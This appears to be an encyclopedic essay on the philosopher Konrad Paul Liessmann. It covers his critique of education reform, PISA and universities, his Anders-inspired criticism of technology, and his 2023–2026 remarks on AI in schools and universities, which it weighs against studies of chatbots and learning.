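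The reviewers of *Theorie der Unbildung* mainly attacked his standard of comparison. In *Theorie der Unbildung und Theorien der Bildung* (2007), Alexander Schneider called the book a rather angry pamphlet that never properly defines Bildung. Drawing on the historian Reinhart Koselleck, he showed that the concept had always mixed a religious promise, practical achievement and a claim to power. Schneider could not tell whether Liessmann was mourning lost knowledge or lost authority, and suspected him of posing as a guardian of the grail. He overstates his claim that Liessmann does not engage with later thinkers, since the central chapter discusses Hegel, Nietzsche and Adorno at length. But his question about authority is a good one, because Liessmann himself describes how the educated middle class of the nineteenth century used culture to make up for its lack of money and political power.

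Christiane Thompson (2007), a scholar of education at Halle, welcomed Liessmann's attack on reforms that she thought too few people had discussed in public. She doubted, however, that a pure idea of Bildung had ever been available as a standard for judging the present, and pointed out that Liessmann himself concedes the idea was never free of conceit and false hopes. In her view, the book still gets its force from his writing as an intellectual who knows what Bildung "really" was, and she wondered whether it would have caused such a stir without the polemic.

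The argument for competence orientation is stronger than Liessmann's caricature of it. In 1971 the German educationist Heinrich Roth used the word "competence" to explain *Mündigkeit*, the ability to judge and act for oneself, which is also Liessmann's goal. The usual definition comes from the psychologist Franz Weinert, who in 2001 described competences as the abilities and skills a person needs to solve certain problems, together with the willingness to use them responsibly in changing situations. Eckhard Klieme and colleagues adopted this definition in their 2003 report on German education standards and tied competences to particular subjects. A competence in this sense includes both knowledge and the ability to use it.

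Research on reading partly supports both sides. In 1989 Weinert, Wolfgang Schneider and Joachim Körkel gave German schoolchildren a story about a football match. Children who knew a lot about football but did poorly on general ability tests understood and remembered it better than high-scoring children who knew little about the game. Liessmann is therefore right that reading depends on knowledge of the subject, and that a curriculum cannot treat its content as arbitrary. But Weinert had helped to show this twelve years before he defined competence, so his definition does not assume that skills are independent of knowledge. The harm comes from curricula and tests that list skills without the knowledge they require.

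### What tests can measure

Andreas Schleicher, who runs PISA for the OECD, has long argued that countries can learn from comparison what other school systems achieve and where their own fails. His best case is Germany in 2000, where more than a fifth of 15-year-olds were very weak readers and family background affected results more than in almost any other country. Both problems had received little attention in national debate. Children from poor families gain more from the discovery of such problems than the well educated do, and Liessmann gives this too little weight.

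PISA scores also predict later education. *Pathways to Success*, a Canadian study that the OECD published in 2010, followed young people who had taken the first PISA test. Those who read well at 15 were much more likely to go to university later, even after accounting for family background. It is harder to show that the reforms after PISA worked. Germany's reading score rose from 484 points in 2000 to 509 in 2015, but was down to 480 in 2022. The pandemic and changes in the pupil population probably explain part of the fall, so the figures are weak evidence for or against competence-based teaching.

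Liessmann could accept all of this and still deny that PISA measures Bildung. In *Akademische Bildung*, a graduation speech first published in 2012, he says graduates should understand what science is, including that its results are provisional. They should also have a historical sense, an awareness that things could have turned out differently, and aesthetic and moral sensibility, including tact and command of language. He argues that no test can detect these qualities, because people acquire them through chance, experience and encounters with teachers who show a certain attitude.

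Liessmann is probably right that a two-hour test cannot capture tact. But the argument also weakens his own case, because if nobody can measure Bildung, he cannot easily show that it has declined. He says that general knowledge is disappearing at breakneck speed, and cites politicians who know no history and a Salzburg premiere audience that applauded in the middle of an aria from *La Traviata*. These are anecdotes, and earlier audiences were noisy too. PISA measures less than its admirers sometimes suggest, but its results can at least disprove their beliefs.

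### Who should go to university

According to Schneider, Austria had about 20,000 students in the early 1960s and more than 200,000 by 2007. Liessmann's ideal comes from the older, smaller university. Schlögl, writing on academic freedom in Austria, describes the university of the Habsburg monarchy as conservative and elitist. Entry is still unequal despite wider access. Austrian student surveys have repeatedly found that children whose parents have the Matura are more than twice as likely to enter university as other children. A university that admits fewer people may therefore select by family as well as by talent, unless it takes steps to prevent this.

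In the graduation speech, Liessmann accused politicians of wanting more degrees but dreading more students, and therefore making everyone finish as fast as possible. He linked this to the plagiarism scandals of the time, one of which forced the German defence minister Karl-Theodor zu Guttenberg to resign in 2011. If the state treats a degree as job training, he argued, nobody will care much about its scholarly quality. But the scandals are poor evidence about the effects of Bologna, because two of the politicians he named, Annette Schavan and Pál Schmitt, received their doctorates in 1980 and 1992, long before the reform.

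By June 2026 he had hardly changed his mind. He told Sichrovsky that universities should save on management before teaching, and he blamed the reforms for the expense of management. He said Bologna had forced universities to build up an extremely costly administration. He recalled that a rector used to be a professor with time off from teaching and a small allowance, and said that since the 2002 act rectors have seen themselves as managers of companies, which universities are not. He did not say how much Bologna administration costs, so it is unclear how much teaching such savings would protect.

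His main proposal is to move vocational degrees to the *Fachhochschulen*. Universities would then concentrate on research and on professions close to it, and would not have to admit everyone who wants to study something. He opposed letting the Fachhochschulen award doctorates because they would then turn into universities. He also said that Austria had systematically devalued apprenticeships, skilled trades and technical schools by treating people as if they counted only if they had a degree.

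That last point is his strongest, since a country can respect electricians without sending them to university. Supporters of wider access would answer that graduates in Austria, as in other OECD countries, earn more on average and are less often unemployed, and that people who recommend trades tend to recommend them for other people's children. Teaching and medicine are also hard to classify under the division, because they are both jobs and sciences. In Nationalrat (2026), the provisional record of a parliamentary sitting on 9 July, one speaker raised similar questions, connecting high drop-out rates with the admission rules and asking whether Austria offers too many courses in too many places and could merge some institutions.

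### Gender-neutral and simplified German

Liessmann objects to changes in written German out of the same concern for language as a part of Bildung. In 2014 he signed a letter against gender-neutral spelling that complained of a tiny percentage of "militant language feminists" imposing their will on a majority of almost 90 per cent. He himself said that capital letters inside words, slashes and underscores make German tortured and unreadable. Whether they make it tortured is a matter of taste, but researchers have tested the claim about readability. In 2007 Friederike Braun and colleagues gave people a medicine leaflet in several versions, and those who read gender-neutral wording remembered as much as the others. Dagmar Stahlberg and Sabine Sczesny had found in 2001 that German speakers name fewer women when a question, such as one about their favourite politician, uses only the masculine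 form. Such results do not oblige anyone to write a capital I inside a word, but they show that the spelling addresses a real effect.

He dismissed *Leichte Sprache* (simplified German) as *seichte Sprache* (shallow language). This is often true of its style, but his own ideal of *Mündigkeit* (autonomy) is a reason to support it, because people who can read a letter from the housing office themselves no longer need someone else to explain it.

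## His criticism of technology and artificial intelligence, and the replies

Liessmann owes the main ideas of his criticism of technology to Günther Anders (1902–1992), a philosopher he knew during the last decade of Anders's life. Anders studied under Husserl and Heidegger, was Hannah Arendt's first husband, and fled from the Nazis to Paris and then to the United States, where he worked for a while in a factory. He settled in Vienna in 1950 as a freelance writer. His main work is *Die Antiquiertheit des Menschen* (roughly "The Obsolescence of Human Beings"), published in two volumes in 1956 and 1980.

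### Promethean shame and the Promethean gap

Anders begins the book's first essay with a diary entry from March 1942. He had gone to an exhibition of machines in California with a friend he calls T. When one of the most complicated machines started up, T. lowered his eyes, fell silent and hid his hands behind his back. Anders concluded that T. thought of his hands as clumsy, outdated tools with no place among such precise equipment. He named the feeling Promethean shame, after the Titan who gave humans fire. In his view, T. was ashamed of his origin, because engineers had calculated every part of the machine while his own body was a product of the accident of birth. Anders thought people also envied products for being replaceable, because a person, unlike a burnt-out bulb, has no identical successors.

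The Promethean gap is the distance between what people can produce and what they can imagine, feel or answer for. Anders's main example is the atomic bomb. A bomber crew can kill a hundred thousand people in one flight, but nobody can mourn or repent so many deaths. Anders therefore wanted people to train their moral imagination until it caught up with what they were able to do.

In the first essay, Anders also writes that during the Korean War the American authorities took a decision about escalation away from General Douglas MacArthur and left it to an "electric brain". Anders found this humiliating whatever the machine answered, because people had trusted a calculation over their own judgment. Historians explain MacArthur's dismissal without any such machine, so the story is more useful as an illustration than as history.

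In his 2002 monograph on Anders, subtitled philosophy "in the age of technological revolutions", Liessmann presents him as a theorist of technology in general, though many readers had known him chiefly as an opponent of nuclear weapons. Liessmann also takes seriously Anders's method of deliberate exaggeration. Anders believed that some dangers are too familiar to notice, so a writer has to enlarge them, as a microscope enlarges a cell. Anders's claim that technology has replaced humanity as the subject of history is one such exaggeration. The method explains a good deal about Liessmann's own polemics, but it also makes them hard to test, since an author can always reply that he meant to overstate.

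The idea of the gap has held up better than the idea of the shame. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, and a phone can now beat any grandmaster, yet people play more chess than ever and seem unashamed. Anyone can check the gap case by case, since it does not depend on what people secretly feel in front of machines.

### Cars, phones and record players

In essays from 1995, Liessmann criticised the car and even compared it with Nazi crimes. Anders had laid the groundwork by treating both the death camps and the bomb as signs of a world in which people do their part of a process without picturing the result. But the comparison fails because the Nazis singled out people for who they were and set out to kill them, whereas drivers, carmakers and road planners don't want anyone to die. It also risks making genocide look like just another harm caused by modern organisation.

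People have also been less numb to road deaths than the comparison implies. Austria's road deaths fell from 2,948 in 1972 to 1,210 in 1995 and about 400 a year recently, after seat-belt laws, stricter drink-driving limits and safer cars. A milder version of Liessmann's point is still true. Societies accept a predictable number of deaths every year for convenience and rarely discuss it.

In 2001 he argued in the Berlin daily *Der Tagesspiegel* that small devices feel like freedom while they direct their owners' behaviour. A mobile phone, for example, lets its owner call from anywhere, so other people soon expect an answer from anywhere, and someone who switches it off has to explain why. This expectation is harder to resist than an order because no one gave an order. In *Betreutes Denken*, a column about the 2026 symposium, Burtscher (2026) listed newer cases: drivers who get lost following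 the satnav, viewers who no longer look for a film because Netflix suggests one, and people who check the weather on an app instead of looking out of the window.

*Neue Menschen!* (2016), the symposium volume on human enhancement, moves from devices to the body. Its subtitle contains the verbs *bilden*, *optimieren* and *perfektionieren* (to educate, optimise and perfect). Anders had already described "human engineering", experiments that pushed the body to its limits so that it could keep up with machines. Someone ashamed of having a body that nobody designed might well want it redesigned. On Liessmann's idea of Bildung, educating differs from optimising and perfecting because people educate themselves through their own effort, while a drug or implant works without it. The British philosopher John Harris has a good counterargument. If it is right for schools to make children cleverer, he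 argues, a safe drug with the same effect would be right too. A defender of Bildung then has to show that the effort has a value apart from the result.

*Der Plattenspieler* (2025) is much more affectionate, so Liessmann evidently does not object to machines as such. The owner of a record player has to choose a record and turn it over after about twenty minutes, whereas a streaming service can keep selecting music indefinitely. Yet the gramophone once had a critic like Liessmann, the American bandmaster John Philip Sousa, who warned in 1906 that "mechanical music" would stop people from singing and playing for themselves. He was partly right about music in the home, but amateur music survived, and people are now nostalgic for the gramophone.

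### Kant and supervised thinking

The 2026 symposium's theme of supervised thinking goes back to Kant's 1784 essay on enlightenment. Kant calls *Unmündigkeit* (immaturity) self-incurred when people lack courage rather than understanding. His examples are a book that thinks for the reader, a pastor who serves as a conscience and a doctor who decides on a diet. Such a person says, "I need not think, if only I can pay." In the theme text, which Ö1 used to announce its broadcast from Lech, the organisers ask why people so happily surrender their sovereignty to other authorities and to AI. They wonder whether Kant's explanation, laziness, is enough, or whether society is turning away from free inquiry, personal freedom and democratic politics.

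Liessmann applies the diagnosis to more than machines. In June 2026 he told Sichrovsky that people might now expect too much of the state, namely all-round care (*Rundumbetreuung*) that was perhaps not even desirable. He cited Humboldt's view that the state is responsible for its citizens' security, not their happiness. In Lech he extended the diagnosis to advertising and public broadcasters.

The concept is so broad that it is open to an objection Harald Sonderegger, president of the Vorarlberg parliament, raised at the opening. He said that supervised thinking had always existed and that the more interesting question was how much of it people should allow, News.at reported. Kant's own example of the doctor supports Sonderegger, since a patient with cancer would be foolish to rely on his own understanding. A workable test, which Liessmann has not proposed, might be whether people can check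 their guide's advice, or find another guide if the advice is bad.

The argument about Peter Thiel in the debate with Bleisch that followed was on the same theme. Burtscher explains that the Wiener Festwochen cancelled the event because some artists would otherwise have boycotted the festival. He sides with Liessmann, writing that supervised thinking begins where others decide which ideas the public can cope with. Liessmann wanted people to learn to tolerate positions even when they seem "very crude and outlandish". Bleisch thought some positions had no place in a debate but, according to Marte, still hoped that liberal thinking would regain its strength and that people who think differently would stay interesting. The two therefore differed little in principle. In his question about fear in the Thiel case, Liessmann overlooks that an artist who refuses to share a programme with someone is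 also exercising independent judgment.

### What he has said about AI

On 7 November 2023, Austrian television broadcast a discussion of AI that Liessmann moderated with the presenter Barbara Stöckl. His role was to ask questions, which included what AI is, whether it can decide as well as people or better, and what rules it needs, according to *ORF* (2023), the University of Lucerne's notice about the programme. In the June 2026 interview he mentioned AI only in passing, when he ironically asked Sichrovsky whether the state should cut culture in favour of science because AI is the future and nobody needs the opera. He went on to defend culture as a public concern.

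On 23 September 2026, during the evening in Lech with the novelist Raphaela Edelbauer, Bleisch said that recent warnings about AI by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, irritated her. She could not tell whether they were company strategy or real concern. Liessmann answered with Plato's cave, in which prisoners see only shadows on a wall and take them for reality. "We are Platonic cave dwellers," he said, and others supply the shadows. Edelbauer thought that even the companies could no longer follow what was happening, so the public had to accept their statements without being able to check them (News.at).

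The cave image is partly apt, since outsiders see little of what happens inside an AI company. But unlike the prisoners in the cave, they have ways to learn more. Independent researchers test released models, and parliaments can demand documents and access. If the public sees too little, that is a reason to use such powers, though Liessmann did not draw this conclusion.

Edelbauer also described films and books that AI would make to each customer's order, and asked what a society would do without works that people know in common. Liessmann called this a horrifying idea but doubted that people would enjoy it for long, because they want more than what they already know. "We are simply curious beings," he said. His hopefulness is surprising, since he co-directed a symposium on the new pleasure in *Unmündigkeit*, and if people gladly hand over their thinking, it is unclear why they would stay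 curious.

The next day, in the opening debate, he warned of a "virtual loop" at universities, in which students write their papers with AI and examiners grade them with AI. Each side would get what it needs, a degree or a finished assessment, without anyone having to think. This would be *Unbildung* in a pure form. He said that universities were systematically undermining pride in one's own thinking and no longer encouraged critical objection. He predicted that those who keep away from AI, though perhaps at a disadvantage now, would soon be in great demand "because they alone can still use AI sensibly".

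News.at quotes that version. Marte gives a softer one, in which people who do not surrender to the technology uncritically may be especially sought after. In Burtscher's version, the winners are those who use less AI. Bleisch stressed the value of dissent, and neither News.at nor Marte reports that she disputed the prediction.

### AI-written theses and the Darmstadt example

According to Burtscher, Liessmann also said that most theses are now written with AI and that this is allowed. "Written with AI" can mean that students used it for help or that it wrote the thesis for them. Hochschule Darmstadt's *Mehr als 90% der Studierenden nutzen KI-basierte Tools wie ChatGPT fürs Studium* (2025) reports that more than 90 per cent of 4,910 students surveyed at 395 German institutions used AI tools for their studies, up from 63 per cent in 2023. But the tools included the translation program DeepL,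 and the figure doesn't show how many students let AI write their theses. Weiss (2026), in *KI an Unis*, asked universities and *Fachhochschulen* about their rules and found that the rules differed in detail but all allowed students to use AI for support and required them to work out the thesis themselves. Liessmann is probably right that most students use AI at some stage, but it is unproven that most leave the writing to it.

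The European Union's AI Act classes systems that evaluate learning outcomes as high-risk and requires human oversight of them. The Act does not forbid AI grading, and an examiner can approve an AI's grade without reading the thesis. The danger is real, but Liessmann gave no example of a university where this has happened.

According to Burtscher, Liessmann gave an example of resistance from the university in Darmstadt, where he said professors and students had unanimously decided to do without AI. There is no sign that the whole university made such a decision. TU Darmstadt (2026) issued a guide in March to help students and staff use AI thoughtfully and transparently, and its mechanical engineering department lets lecturers set their own rules for each course and examination (TU Darmstadt, 2025). Liessmann may have meant an agreement within one institute or seminar, which would be compatible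 with these policies, but nothing published confirms it.

The philosophy institute at the Universität Greifswald would have been a better-documented case for him to choose. It restricts generative AI in theses and explains why in its *Handreichung zur Verwendung von KI in Qualifikationsarbeiten* (2026), under a heading that recommends studying philosophy "with natural intelligence". Martin Lenz takes a middle course in *Philosophie studieren mit KI* (Handling Ideas, 2026). He rejects the argument that AI is forbidden because using it is cheating, and wants teachers to say what a course should teach and whether AI helps or hinders that. Teachers would then forbid students to use AI to build the argument in an essay meant to teach that skill, but perhaps not to correct their commas.

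### What experiments show about AI and learning

Burtscher disagrees with Liessmann on one point. He writes that journalists like himself use AI to speed up research and check counterarguments, and that anyone who does this remains in charge of the thinking. In his view, problems start when people adopt the result without checking it. He also asked a chatbot the symposium's question about Kant, and quotes its answer that people give up small mental efforts because doing so is convenient, quick and often even seems reasonable.

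In a study published in 2025, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues tested something close to this distinction in a Turkish high school. Nearly a thousand pupils practised mathematics in four sessions and then sat an exam without help. The researchers randomly assigned whole classes to practise with only books and notes, with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, or with a tutoring version of the same model. Teachers had supplied the tutor with solutions and hints, and it was not supposed to reveal the answer. During practice, pupils with the chatbot scored 48 per cent higher than those with only books and notes, and pupils with the tutor scored 127 per cent higher. In the exam, the chatbot group scored 17 per cent lower than the group without AI, and the tutor group scored about the same as the group without AI.

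Liessmann can cite the 17 per cent, while his critics can cite the tutor, which removed the harm but did not raise exam results. The most awkward finding for Burtscher is that pupils in the chatbot group did not think they had learned less. People who let a chatbot think for them may feel in charge throughout. Burtscher is an experienced journalist and the pupils were teenagers learning new material, so the result may not apply to him. Models have also improved greatly since the experiment, when the chatbot got only about half the problems right. A more accurate chatbot would mislead pupils less often but give them even less reason to work out the answers themselves.

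A small 2025 study by Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology is relevant to Liessmann's claim about pride in one's own thinking. They had 54 adults write short essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no aid, and asked afterwards whether the essay was their own. In the unaided group, 16 of 18 claimed full ownership, compared with 9 of 18 in the ChatGPT group. Most of the ChatGPT group also could not correctly quote a sentence from the essay they had just handed in. These results are close to what Liessmann describes, though feeling that an essay is less one's own is not quite the same as losing pride in thinking.

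A later session of the same study is relevant to his prediction. Eighteen of the participants swapped conditions, and those who had first written unaided and then used ChatGPT remembered more of their essays than those who had switched the other way. With so few people, this is only weak evidence that it helps to learn a skill before using a machine for part of it. Petra Gehring, a philosopher at TU Darmstadt, and Reinmann argue for the same order in *Vom Wert des eigenen Denkens* (2026). They say that anyone who wants to use AI with confidence must reliably learn to think without it.

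None of this supports the stronger prediction that only abstainers will know how to use AI. Someone who has never used it will not know where it often goes wrong. Abstainers do not yet have an advantage in the labour market either. The consultancy PwC, which sells advice on AI, found in 2025 that jobs requiring AI skills paid 56 per cent more on average than similar jobs that did not. Marte's softer version is much easier to defend, because it only requires people to keep their judgment while using AI.

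### Precht, catastrophe and regulation

Liessmann once attacked Richard David Precht as an education expert, but Precht now shares most of his worries and is the gloomier of the two. Precht gave the first lecture at Lech in 2026, on the paradoxes of defending freedom, and published a book that autumn on how AI is abolishing culture. In November he told Sichrovsky (2026), in *Richard David Precht über KI*, that people would probably unlearn thinking as they had unlearned map-reading and mental arithmetic. He called lessons in using AI "illusory nonsense" and wanted schools to teach understanding and judgment, appealing to Humboldt in terms similar to Liessmann's.

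Liessmann and Precht disagree about how artificial intelligence will affect curiosity. Precht said in Passau that children who have a source that answers every question from an early age will eventually have no real curiosity, according to News.at's *Philosoph Precht* (2026). Liessmann expects curiosity to survive. Neither offers evidence, and the children growing up with such machines are still too young to show who is right.

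Precht also answers Bleisch's question about the warnings from AI companies, which he does not think are a publicity stunt. He thinks the companies fear that rapid progress will make investments obsolete before they pay off, which could burst the AI bubble. He considers the idea of AI turning against humans a "ghost debate", a judgment that many AI researchers reject.

Liessmann took no position on that question in his public statements from 2023 to 2026, nor has he said how states should regulate AI. The ethicist Peter G. Kirchschläger, a guest in the 2023 television discussion, proposes an international regulator at the United Nations and wants classrooms free of AI (Kromp, 2026, *Peter G. Kirchschläger*). Liessmann asked for a democratic decision on gender-inclusive language, and he could apply the same standard to AI in schools and universities, since there has hardly been a democratic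 decision about introducing it there.
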